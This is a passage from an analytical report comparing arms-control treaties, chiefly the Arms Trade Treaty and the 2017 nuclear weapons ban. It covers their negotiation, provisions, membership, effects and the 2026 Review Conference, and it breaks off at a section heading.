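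The treaty's supporters treated a veto differently depending on who used it. After the United States and Russia held up the treaty in July 2012, the supporters went back to negotiate. They outvoted Iran, North Korea and Syria within a week when those three states held it up in March 2013. The consensus rule gave states whose participation the majority wanted, above all the United States, much more protection than other states.

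### What the search for consensus did to the text

Most of the compromises therefore suited the United States and other exporters. In 2012, American negotiators had opposed including ammunition. The final text covers it, but in a separate article with fewer obligations. The treaty also affirms each state's right to regulate guns within its own territory, which let the head of the American delegation say that it did not affect Americans' constitutional right to own firearms.

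The negotiators left out a ban on arming rebels and other non-state groups, although Syria said more than 120 countries had asked for wording on unauthorised users. Russia and India both said they were dissatisfied partly because of this omission. Syria accused some of the treaty's supporters of wanting to keep arming its opponents. The treaty also lacks the limits on weapons production that Pakistan had wanted, and it exempts weapons that a state moves abroad for its own forces.

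A less obvious gap is that the treaty does not say whether it covers gifts and loans of weapons. India complained that the text left them out, though many governments read "export" as including them. In *Supranational small arms control and the challenges of dichotomization* (2024), a peer-reviewed legal study, Alwishewa argues that different obligations for arms sales and military aid weaken controls on small arms. The gap has mattered more since 2022, because much of the weaponry sent to Ukraine has been aid.

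The supporters did secure a way to amend the treaty without consensus. Since December 2020, six years after the treaty entered into force, parties have been able to adopt amendments by a three-quarters majority if they cannot reach consensus, though an amendment binds only the parties that accept it.

### The bans and the risk test

Article 6 contains the absolute bans, which apply whatever the military or commercial benefit of a transfer. A party may not authorise a transfer that would violate a UN Security Council embargo or another of its treaty obligations. Nor may it authorise one if it knows that the recipient would use the arms to commit genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes.

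Article 7 applies to exports that Article 6 does not forbid. The exporting state must assess whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate terrorism, organised crime or serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. It must also take into account the risk of serious violence against women and children. It then considers measures that might reduce the danger, such as training or guarantees from the buyer. If an "overriding risk" of harm remains, it must refuse the export.

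Suppose a company in a member state applies to sell 1,000 guided bombs to an air force that is fighting rebels at home. UN investigators have blamed that air force for three strikes on crowded markets in two years. The treaty classes these bombs as munitions, so both articles apply. But the government would not have to include the sale in its annual report to the treaty's secretariat, because the reporting duty covers only the main weapons, such as the aircraft that drop the bombs.

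Officials start with Article 6. The buyer is not under a UN embargo. The bombs have a single warhead, so the 2008 ban on cluster bombs would not block the sale even if the exporter belonged to it. The remaining test is whether the government knows that the air force would use the bombs for war crimes. The three strikes are evidence of a pattern, but the government can reply that it does not know how the buyer will use the next delivery. That reply would be much harder to defend if the government had an intercepted plan to bomb a fourth market.

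Under Article 7, suppose that officials put the chance of a serious violation at 40%, and that the buyer's promise to accept training and a list of protected sites lowers it to 30%. The decision now depends on what "overriding" means:

- Switzerland has declared that it will refuse an export if harm is more likely than not, so on this reading the sale could go ahead.
- New Zealand reads the phrase as "substantial risk", and a 30% chance of a war crime would probably count.
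- A government that weighs the risk against the benefits for peace and security could approve the sale even at 60%.

Liechtenstein raised this ambiguity in 2013. Reassured by the French text, which uses the word "preponderant" for the risk, it concluded that only the harmful consequences should count. But each exporting government makes its own assessment, and no treaty body can overrule it. If the air force hits another market after the licence is issued, the treaty only encourages the government to reassess the licence.

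### Who joined

Fifty states had ratified by September 2014, and the treaty entered into force on 24 December. By 24 August 2026 it had 118 parties and 25 states that had signed but not ratified, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026).

The United States is still formally one of the 25. It signed in September 2013, and Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in December 2016, but the Senate never voted on it. President Trump announced at a National Rifle Association convention in April 2019 that he was rejecting the treaty, and on 18 July his administration notified the UN that the United States did not intend to become a party. The Stimson Center's *The Arms Trade Treaty at Ten* points out that President Biden's 2023 policy on arms transfers was close to the treaty's standards. He had not reaffirmed the signature by then, however. The US signature therefore signalled an intent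 to join for less than six years, but the concessions that helped to secure it remain in the treaty.

China, which had objected to adoption by vote, joined in July 2020, so the vote did not permanently keep a major exporter out. *How Progressives Enable China's Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Bromund and Mosley 2023), a Heritage Foundation report, argues that China wanted applause during the pandemic and has since kept arming abusive governments. The foundation has opposed the treaty from the start, but nobody has shown that China has become more restrained in its arms exports. Russia and India have not signed the treaty.

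The table shows the ten largest exporters of major weapons, such as aircraft, ships, tanks and missiles. The shares come from *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Exporter | Share of world exports, 2021–25 | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% | Signed 2013, renounced 2019 |
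| France | 9.8% | Party |
| Russia | 6.8% | Never signed |
| Germany | 5.7% | Party |
| China | 5.6% | Party since 2020 |
| Italy | 5.1% | Party |
| Israel | 4.4% | Signed, not ratified |
| United Kingdom | 3.4% | Party |
| South Korea | 3.0% | Party |
| Spain | 2.3% | Party |

Nineteen of the 25 largest arms exporters are parties to the treaty. They account for about 42% of world arms exports, the same share as the United States alone. The same 19 countries had about 36% in 2016–20, and their share rose mainly because Russia's exports fell by 64%. These figures leave out most small arms, which the treaty also covers.

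### Did the treaty change exports?

No study has yet settled this. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and two other research organisations began reviewing the treaty's influence. Britain is paying for the work, which UNIDIR's *Evaluating the impact of the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026) calls "the first comprehensive review" of the subject.

Existing studies mostly examine laws and paperwork. A paper from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, compared 58 of the parties' initial reports and the laws of 20 states. It found that parties had generally put the Article 6 bans into national law or policy, and that their tests for violations of humanitarian and human rights law were similar or nearly identical. The parties differed widely in how they judged an export's effect on peace and security. The study deliberately did not examine which sales governments approved.

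In *The Arms Trade Treaty at 10*, the Stimson Center credits the treaty with prompting many governments to adopt or improve export rules, but says it is arguably too early to measure the wider effect. Article 5 requires every party to have a national system for controlling arms transfers, yet just over half still lack one, according to Wilton Park's *Effective implementation of the ATT* (2026), the record of a British-sponsored meeting. Most of the big exporters had such systems before 2013, so the treaty could change the most in countries that export few weapons.

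A proper test would compare how members' arms sales to abusive governments changed after they joined with how such sales changed in similar countries that stayed out. This is difficult because states with good human rights records were more likely to ratify. EU members had also agreed to similar export criteria in 2008, five years before the treaty, so a French or German official who refuses a licence today might have refused it under the EU rules alone.

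Research on embargoes shows that statistical tests of this kind are possible. Baronchelli (2021) analysed small arms exports between 9,275 pairs of countries from 1990 to 2017, allowing for factors that normally affect trade. Embargoes reduced exports by about 33% on average, but UN embargoes had no significant effect of their own. Most of these data predate the treaty, so they provide little direct evidence about it. But they give reason to doubt that Article 6 achieves much by repeating the duty to obey UN embargoes, unless governments also enforce them.

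### Sales to Saudi Arabia and Israel

The war in Yemen was the treaty's first major test. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing the country in March 2015, three months after the treaty entered into force, and UN investigators documented strikes on markets, weddings and hospitals. Britain, a leading sponsor of the treaty, kept supplying Saudi Arabia with aircraft and bombs. In June 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted unlawfully by not assessing whether past Saudi strikes broke the laws of war. The government then made that assessment, described the possible violations as isolated incidents and resumed licensing arms sales in 2020. The High Court rejected a second challenge in 2023.

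Germany largely stopped its arms sales to Saudi Arabia in late 2018 because Saudi agents had murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, not because of air strikes in Yemen. Britain, which had accepted the same treaty, made the opposite decision. Other parties have continued to sell. George and colleagues report that Saudi Arabia took 28% of Spain's exports of major weapons in 2021–25, 27% of Canada's and 30% of Belgium's.

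The war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, led to more refusals, though governments limited most of them. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 export licences for Israel but exempted F-35 fighter parts that went into an international supply pool. In August 2025 Germany, which supplied 31% of Israel's imported major weapons in 2021–25, stopped approving exports of arms for use in Gaza. It lifted the restriction that November, after a ceasefire.

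A Dutch court went further in February 2024, when the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel, citing a clear risk of serious violations under EU rules and the Arms Trade Treaty. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the decision belonged to the government, but told it to reassess the licence. National courts can therefore give the risk test some force that the treaty's institutions lack, at least where judges are independent and campaigners have the right to sue. In these cases, though, the courts relied heavily on EU rules or similar national criteria.

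Even if every member of the treaty had stopped sending arms to Israel, it would still have had its main supplier, the United States, which is not a member. The United States provided 68% of Israel's imported major weapons in 2021–25, and 77% of Saudi Arabia's.

### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

These disputes have come up cautiously at the treaty's meetings. Control Arms' *Activity Report 2025* (2026) records that the campaign coalition asked parties to discuss how they take International Court of Justice rulings into account under Articles 6 and 7. The coalition also pointed them to UN reports on arms transfers to Israel, Myanmar and Sudan, and called for talks on parts and components, which parties took up in 2026.

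Ninety-one of the 118 parties, including China, attended the annual conference in Geneva in August 2026. They endorsed new voluntary guidance on assessing the risk of violence against women and children, and encouraged further discussion of Articles 6 and 7. The final report urges parties to submit their overdue reports "without exception", but does not condemn any particular sale.

Parties are also trying to agree on what the treaty should achieve. In August 2025 they decided to draw up their first five-year strategy by August 2027. Wilton Park's *Advancing the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026) explains that one purpose is to measure the treaty's impact better; more than ten years after it entered into force, parties still had no agreed way to do so.

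## The nuclear weapons ban of 2017, made without any nuclear-armed state

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in New York in July 2017, outlaws nuclear weapons for every state that joins it. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. None of them took part in the negotiations, and none has joined. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty had accepted a consensus rule to win American support, but supporters of the nuclear ban expected the nuclear-armed states to stay away and wrote a treaty that could enter into force without them.

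The ban's supporters were reacting to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but sets no date by which the other five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) must give theirs up. Article VI only obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Forty years after the treaty took effect, the five still held thousands of warheads, and the Conference on Disarmament had negotiated nothing since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

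### From Oslo to the General Assembly

In 2010 the NPT's members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, agreed by consensus on a document that expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway took up the phrase and hosted a meeting in Oslo in March 2013 to discuss those consequences. Delegates from 127 states heard doctors, relief workers and scientists describe the effects of a nuclear explosion on a city. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, concluded that no state or international body could adequately help the survivors. The five nuclear-weapon states had agreed among themselves not to attend, arguing that the meeting would distract from practical steps.

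Mexico held a second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, with 146 states. Its chair called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument and described the meeting as a "point of no return". The third conference, in Vienna that December, drew 158 states, including the United States and Britain for the first time. Austria ended it with a pledge to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Austria made the pledge in its own name, so no other state could block it, and more than 120 states later endorsed it.

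The General Assembly then set up a working group, open to every UN member, which met in Geneva in 2016 under the Assembly's voting rules. The nuclear-armed states boycotted it, but allies such as Australia, Germany and Japan attended and argued for gradual steps instead of a ban. On the last day, 19 August, many delegates expected a compromise report to pass without a vote, but Australia objected and asked for one. Supporters of a ban, no longer bound by the compromise, then strengthened the report's recommendation that the Assembly convene negotiations in 2017, and won the vote 68 to 22. Under consensus rules, Australia's objection would have blocked the report.

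| Decision | Date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group recommends negotiations | 19 August 2016 | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| First Committee approves the resolution | 27 October 2016 | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| General Assembly opens negotiations | 23 December 2016 | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| Conference adopts the treaty | 7 July 2017 | 122 | 1 | 1 |

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the work on the resolution. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, five voted against it in the First Committee, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour. Ten days earlier, the United States had sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote no rather than abstain, and to stay away if talks began. The United States warned that a ban could make it harder for allies to join in nuclear planning or host American weapons, even if it never signed.

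### Planning for the owners' absence

Governments that wanted new law on nuclear weapons had two main designs for a treaty. A comprehensive convention would have set out how states must dismantle their warheads, in what order and under whose inspection. Only states with warheads could seriously negotiate such terms, so this design gave them a veto even without a consensus rule. A ban would state the prohibition first and leave most details of elimination until a nuclear-armed state decided to join, so states without nuclear weapons could finish it by themselves.

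The ban's supporters had several reasons for not waiting for the nuclear-armed states. Those states had shown for two decades that they would not open negotiations on abolition, so trying to include them would probably have meant no treaty. Treaties had already outlawed biological and chemical weapons, and campaigners thought the lack of a similar ban let governments treat nuclear weapons as more legitimate than those weapons. A ban would also challenge the allies that host American bombs or help plan their use. The American paper of October 2016 strengthened this last argument by showing that Washington expected a treaty without nuclear-armed members to affect its alliances.

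In the 1997 landmine negotiations in Oslo, the United States proposed terms that delegates could accept or refuse. In 2017, by contrast, there was no nuclear-armed state in the room to bargain with, so the treaty has no concessions like those in the Arms Trade Treaty and no exception for any existing arsenal.

The disadvantage was just as large, because no government in the nuclear talks owned a warhead, whereas many of the states that banned landmines and cluster munitions had stocks of their own to destroy. The treaty therefore could not eliminate any warheads when it entered into force, and it could affect arsenals only by influencing states that had not joined.

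The General Assembly's resolution encouraged every UN member to attend, so the nuclear-armed states could have argued against the text, even if they were then outvoted. When the conference opened on 27 March 2017, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, stood outside the hall with her British and French colleagues and announced that about 40 countries would not take part. She asked whether anyone believed that North Korea would agree to a ban.

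Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica presided over the negotiations. She circulated a draft on 22 May, after one week of talks, and delegates finished the text in a second session from 15 June to 7 July. They disagreed about whether to go beyond the obvious prohibitions and also ban threats of nuclear use, the transit of weapons and the financing of their production. The final text bans threats but doesn't mention transit or financing, partly because a coastal state could hardly tell whether a passing submarine carried nuclear weapons.

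The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations, attended because its parliament had pressed the government to go. It asked for a vote on the final text and voted against it, saying the treaty was incompatible with its NATO commitments and had weak verification provisions. Singapore abstained. Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify in October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

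### What members may not do

Article 1 of the treaty, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), forbids parties to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer or receive nuclear weapons. Parties also may not use or threaten to use them, or let another state station them on their territory. As in the landmine treaty, a party may not assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty prohibits.

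Little of this is new for a state that belongs to the NPT and has no nuclear-armed ally, since the NPT already forbids it to acquire nuclear weapons. The new rules on threats, assistance and stationing matter more to the 33 "umbrella states", which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's. The *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), Norwegian People's Aid's yearly survey of all 197 states that could join, counts 29 umbrella states in Europe. Norwegian People's Aid supports the treaty, and Austria paid for the survey, so its readings of disputed clauses tend to be strict.

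Even on that strict reading, a party to the treaty can stay in an alliance with a nuclear-armed state. It can generally service an ally's bombers if they also carry ordinary weapons and the mission is not clearly nuclear. It cannot take part in nuclear planning or in exercises that rehearse a nuclear strike. The Philippines and Thailand, both allies of the United States, are parties. No NATO member has tried to join the treaty while staying in NATO, which would mean opting out of a strategy the alliance has adopted by consensus.

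The treaty also deals with past harm. Parties must help people injured on their territory by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, and must clean up contaminated land. Other parties must assist them if able. A party can withdraw on twelve months' notice, twice as long as in the landmine treaty, but not while it is fighting a war.

### How a nuclear-armed state could join

Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state can join the treaty in two ways. It can destroy its weapons first, as South Africa did with six bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991, and then let inspectors confirm that the programme has ended. Or it can join while it still has weapons and commit to a schedule for destroying them.

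| | Destroy, then join | Join, then destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Gone before the treaty binds the state | Off operational status at once and destroyed within ten years |
| Plan | None needed | Draft due within 60 days, followed by a binding plan that the parties approve |
| Inspection | Confirms that the programme has irreversibly ended | Follows the plan until the weapons and facilities are gone or converted |
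| Safeguards agreement | Talks start within 180 days and the agreement takes effect within 18 months | Talks start by the time elimination is complete and the agreement takes effect within 18 months |

The parties set the ten-year limit for dismantling warheads at their first meeting, in 2022. The limit looks ambitious but technically possible. The United States had about 5,042 warheads in early 2026, counting retired ones, so it would have to dismantle about 504 a year. It dismantled only 69 in 2023, but Norwegian People's Aid reports that it dismantled about 1,400 a year in the 1990s. A country that only hosts another state's weapons would have 90 days to get them removed. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey together host about 100 American bombs.

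The treaty assigns inspection to a "competent international authority" without naming one, as the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* points out. Parties were still discussing the authority's composition in 2025.

States without nuclear weapons must accept comprehensive safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which inspectors check that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A party that had accepted the agency's Additional Protocol when the treaty entered into force must keep it. The protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access, which helps them look for undeclared activities. A party that had never accepted the protocol does not have to adopt it, but a former nuclear-armed state must accept safeguards at least that strong.

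### The objections and the replies

The most basic objection from governments that reject the treaty is that nuclear deterrence works. On the day the treaty was adopted, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said that joining was incompatible with deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African diplomat who presided over the treaty's 2026 Review Conference, replied that the idea of keeping the weapons forever without using them "defies credibility", according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report. The evidence cannot settle the disagreement, because eight decades without a nuclear attack could be due to deterrence or to luck. A government's view of the treaty depends largely on which explanation it believes.

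Critics also say, correctly, that the treaty has not removed a single warhead. Its supporters do not deny this. Sanders-Zakre and Shelden, two members of the campaign that promoted the treaty, argue in *One Year In* (2026) that it strengthens norms against nuclear weapons and provides a framework for eliminating them. Norwegian People's Aid adds that ratifications since the pandemic have followed roughly the same path as those of the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention at the same age. This comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sponsored both of those treaties and joined them at the start, while no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban.

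Part of the complaint about verification is that the treaty lets some members keep weaker safeguards than the best available. At the end of 2025, 53 of its 74 parties had the Additional Protocol in force and 21 did not. Most of the 21 have no nuclear facilities to inspect, but Malaysia and Venezuela do. Supporters answer that the NPT does not make the protocol compulsory either, and that the ban at least stops states from giving it up. They can also point to six states that brought basic safeguards into force after signing or joining, among them Guinea-Bissau, Palestine and Timor-Leste. This is a small gain, since none of the six has a nuclear power plant.

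The other part concerns disarmament itself, which Article 4 leaves to an authority that does not yet exist. Norwegian People's Aid replies that a state that joins will have chosen to disarm, so it can be expected to cooperate closely with inspectors. Even if it does, its rivals would still want proof that it had not hidden a few warheads, particularly if they were giving up their own. Supporters are right that nobody can design inspections in detail before knowing which state will disarm, but without those details the treaty is harder to present as a working plan for abolition.

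Opponents also say the ban is divisive and could undermine the NPT, according to *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by the American security organisation NTI. They fear that a state might leave the NPT and claim that membership of the newer treaty was enough, or that the quarrel over the ban would make agreement within the NPT harder. No state has yet left for that reason, and the ban leaves its members' existing treaty obligations in place. The ban is at most a minor cause of the NPT's troubles. The NPT's review conferences have failed three times in a row, but the first failure, in 2015, came two years before the ban and followed a dispute over a nuclear-free zone in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia blocked the final document over wording about a nuclear power plant it had seized in Ukraine.

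The objection that the treaty puts pressure only on democracies is harder to dismiss. Campaigners can petition a Dutch member of parliament or embarrass a Belgian bank, but they have no comparable way to influence the Russian or North Korean government. Norwegian People's Aid itself describes Europe as a "major obstacle" to the treaty and says progress will depend heavily on European policy. If the European allies of the United States were the only states to give up nuclear protection, Russia would gain an advantage without dismantling any of its own weapons.

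Supporters reply that the prohibitions apply equally to every state and that Russia and China care about criticism from Africa, Asia and Latin America, where they seek support. The supporters' best example is the G20 summit of November 2022, where the leaders' declaration, which Russia and China accepted, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats some months earlier and may have helped to secure this wording, though many other governments wanted the same message. Any effect on Russian policy was short-lived. Two years later Russia published a new nuclear doctrine that widened the conditions in which it might use the weapons.

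### A refusal in advance

The nuclear-armed states tried to keep the treaty from binding them indirectly. In their July 2017 statement, France, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any claim that the treaty "reflects or in any way contributes to the development of customary international law". China and Russia joined them in a similar statement in October 2018, and NATO repeated the position in December 2020, a month before the treaty entered into force.

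These statements are clear examples of persistent objection, made before any customary rule could have formed. They also make it harder for one to form. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found no specific customary ban on nuclear weapons, partly because a number of states still adhered to deterrence. Forty-four states now vote against the treaty in the General Assembly, including all nine that have the weapons. A ban has little chance of becoming general law while every nuclear-armed state openly rejects it, even if two-thirds of the world's governments support it.

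### What voters think

Polls usually find large majorities for the ban, even in countries whose governments reject it. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) tested how firm that support is by surveying 1,333 people in Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection. About 75% supported the ban, 17.7% opposed it and the rest were undecided. Randomly chosen respondents also received policy arguments against the treaty or messages that applied social pressure. These lowered support but did not turn a majority against the ban.

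The same three researchers ran a similar experiment with 1,219 Americans, described in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022). Criticism of the kind American officials make reduced support there too. Both experiments suggest that the public likes the idea of a ban but that governments can weaken that support by arguing against it. But the experiments measured reactions to a few sentences in a questionnaire, while a real debate would last for months and include arguments from both sides.

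Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested public opinion much more strongly than any message in a survey. In a 2010 poll reported by Norwegian People's Aid, 85% of Germans wanted American nuclear weapons out of their country. Polls since the invasion show that support for withdrawal has fallen in Germany and the Netherlands, although a majority in both would still accept it as part of an agreement between the United States and Russia. People there have moved towards their governments' existing position that the weapons should go only if Russia gives up something too.

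### Banks and pension funds

In January 2018 ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees, announced that it would sell its investments in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society at home and abroad. The Dutch government had voted against the treaty six months earlier, so the decision suggests that a ban can influence institutions in countries that have not joined it. It does not prove that the treaty was the cause, since Norway's state pension fund had begun to exclude such companies more than ten years earlier.

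The broadest count of investors in nuclear weapons makers comes from PAX, a Dutch peace group, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty. Their February 2025 report found 260 banks, insurers and funds that had significant stakes in 24 companies that make nuclear weapons, or significant loans to them. The count was 287 a year earlier, and Norwegian People's Aid reports that it has fallen every year since the treaty entered into force.

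A small pension fund counts as much as a large asset manager, so the count cannot show whether the companies have less money. Most of the companies also earn their revenue from governments, which will pay for new missiles whatever a Dutch fund decides. The 24 companies work on the arsenals of China, France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list does not cover Russia, North Korea, Pakistan or Israel, which fits the complaint that the pressure is uneven.

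European policy has since moved the other way. In late December 2025 the European Commission approved rules that let investment funds count defence companies, including those involved in nuclear weapons, as meeting environmental and social standards. Nuclear weapon makers face the same campaign as cluster munition makers, who lost investors when governments were buying few of their weapons, but governments are now spending more on nuclear weapons.

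### Allies in the observers' seats

States outside the treaty may observe its meetings, which lets an ally of the United States show interest without accepting any obligation. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, all NATO members, observed the first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022. Supporters saw this as a sign that the boycott was weakening. Germany told the meeting that it could not join while it belonged to a nuclear alliance, but offered to cooperate on helping victims.

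The Netherlands did not return for the second meeting, in late 2023. None of the 31 umbrella states that vote against the treaty attended the third, in March 2025. Norwegian People's Aid links their absence to the tense security situation in Europe. Australia, which abstains in the Assembly's votes on the treaty, has remained interested and sent the deputy speaker of its lower house to the 2026 Review Conference, according to a headline in the newsletter of the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki (*核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (2026)).

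Sweden has moved furthest from its original position. It voted for the treaty in 2017, decided two years later not to sign, and joined NATO in 2024. In October 2025 it appears to have sent aircraft to Steadfast Noon, NATO's yearly nuclear strike exercise, and it now votes against the treaty in the General Assembly. Argentina also supported adoption but now opposes the treaty. Norway, which started the process in 2013, had stopped supporting a ban by the time negotiations began. A government's vote to adopt a treaty is therefore weak evidence of what it will do later, especially if it can still choose to be protected by an ally's nuclear weapons.

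### The arsenals since 2017

The number of nuclear warheads available for military use reached its lowest point, 9,272, in 2017, the year states adopted the ban. It has risen every year since, to 9,745 by early 2026, an increase of about 5%. These are estimates by the Federation of American Scientists, which Norwegian People's Aid publishes.

| State | Warheads available for use, early 2026 | Including retired warheads | Recent direction |
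|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Growing |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Stable, with plans to grow |
| China | 620 | 620 | Growing |
| France | 290 | 370 | Increase announced in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Higher ceiling set in 2021 |
| India | 190 | 190 | Growing |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Growing |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Growing |
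| Total | 9,745 | 12,187 | |

The larger total, which includes retired warheads, has fallen from about 15,000 in 2017 because Russia and the United States are still dismantling weapons they retired earlier, not because of the treaty. They are dismantling them more slowly than before.

China has added some 350 warheads since the start of 2017, when SIPRI estimated its arsenal at about 270. That equals roughly three-quarters of the net world increase. China abstained in the 2016 vote while the other NPT nuclear powers voted no, yet it has built more weapons since then than any of them.

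This growth counts against the claim that stigma would restrain nuclear-armed states within a few years, although the treaty did not cause it. China was responding mainly to the United States, and the arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow collapsed for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. Governments without nuclear weapons are also relying on them more openly. At least 13 umbrella states took part in nuclear exercises or similar displays in 2025, and politicians or commentators in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea have discussed whether their countries should have their own nuclear weapons.

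The treaty may do more to keep its own members from acquiring nuclear weapons than to disarm anyone. Norwegian People's Aid found no violation by any party or signatory in 2025. But no member has yet faced a threat that made nuclear weapons attractive, the way a threat made mines attractive to the five European states that left the landmine ban. Saudi Arabia, which Norwegian People's Aid lists as a state of concern, voted for the text in 2017 but never signed.

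### The Review Conference of 2026

Membership is still growing, but slowly. In 2025, only Ghana ratified the treaty and only Kyrgyzstan signed it. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) reported that these two actions, both on 26 September, brought the number of states that had signed, ratified or acceded to 99, just over half of those eligible. Tonga's accession made it 100, according to The Simons Foundation's *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty*. When the first Review Conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories.

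The conference closed on 4 December after adopting a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes the declaration's attack on "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and its appeal to all other states to join. The parties also promised dialogue with states outside the treaty. Kawasaki reports that the declaration warned against language that makes the spread of nuclear weapons seem normal, and against deploying new types. He connects this with a debate in Japan about whether to relax the ban on nuclear weapons in its territory, in case the United States wants to base a new nuclear cruise missile in East Asia.

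The ban treaty grew out of opposition to consensus rules, yet its members agreed on their declaration by consensus in the same year that the NPT's members failed to reach consensus. The comparison makes the ban look better than it should, because its parties had all accepted its central aim before they met, and the states that would have objected to the declaration had no right to block it.

The parties disagreed more about money than about principle. *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reports that they agreed on an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing, but put off the trust fund meant to pay for it. Kawasaki had noted in September, in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026), that an outline for the fund had already been proposed. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026), a detailed account on a personal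 website, says that the parties gave the question to a special committee. It also lists a UN database to match requests for help with offers, new guidelines on assisting victims and a permanent place for the treaty's 15-member scientific advisory group.

The difficulty over the fund comes from negotiating without the nuclear-armed states. The countries that carried out the nuclear tests are outside the treaty and owe nothing under it, while Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other states tested their bombs, are members with land to clean and people to treat. Any fund would have to rely on members that never had the weapons or on voluntary gifts from states that reject the treaty. France, which tested in Algeria and Polynesia, is changing its compensation law, and Perera reports that its National Assembly passed a reform on the second day of the conference. French campaigners were seeking changes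 to that law well before the ban existed, and France still refuses to join. The parties are due to meet again in late 2028, with Indonesia in the chair.

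## What the four treaties gained in speed and lost in membership

The nuclear weapons ban took less time to negotiate than any of the other three treaties, but none of its members has nuclear weapons. The table compares all four with two treaties that the Conference on Disarmament negotiated under its consensus rule. One is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections. The other is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which Australia took to the General Assembly in 1996 after India blocked it in Geneva.

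The months are counted from the decision to start talks. For landmines, that was Axworthy's invitation of October 1996, and for cluster munitions it was the Oslo Declaration of February 2007. For the Arms Trade Treaty and the nuclear ban, it was the General Assembly's resolutions of December 2009 and December 2016. For chemical weapons, the count starts in March 1980, when the Conference on Disarmament set up its working group, and for the test ban it starts in January 1994, when the Conference opened negotiations.

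| Treaty | Months to adoption | Months to entry into force | Parties, late 2026 | Major military powers outside | Members' share of the weapon or trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | 11 | 29 | 162 | United States, Russia, China, India | About a fifth of 1990s stocks |
| Cluster munitions ban | 15 | 41 | 112 | United States, Russia, China, India | 10–15% of stocks |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 40 | 61 | 118 | United States, Russia, India | About 42% of exports |
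| Nuclear weapons ban | 6.5 | 49 | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states | None |
| CWC | About 150 | About 205 | More than 190 | None | More than 90% of stocks |
| CTBT | 32 | Not in force | About 178 ratifications | United States, Russia, China and India have not ratified | About 5% of warheads |

These shares are rough estimates. Members of the landmine ban have destroyed 55 million mines. Campaign researchers estimated global stocks in the mid-1990s at about 260 million, but they may have greatly overstated China's share. CWC members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and have destroyed all of them, while South Korea estimates that North Korea, which never joined, has between 2,500 and 5,000 tonnes. The CTBT figure counts only French and British warheads, because no other nuclear-armed state has an active ratification.

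### How much of the speed came from the method

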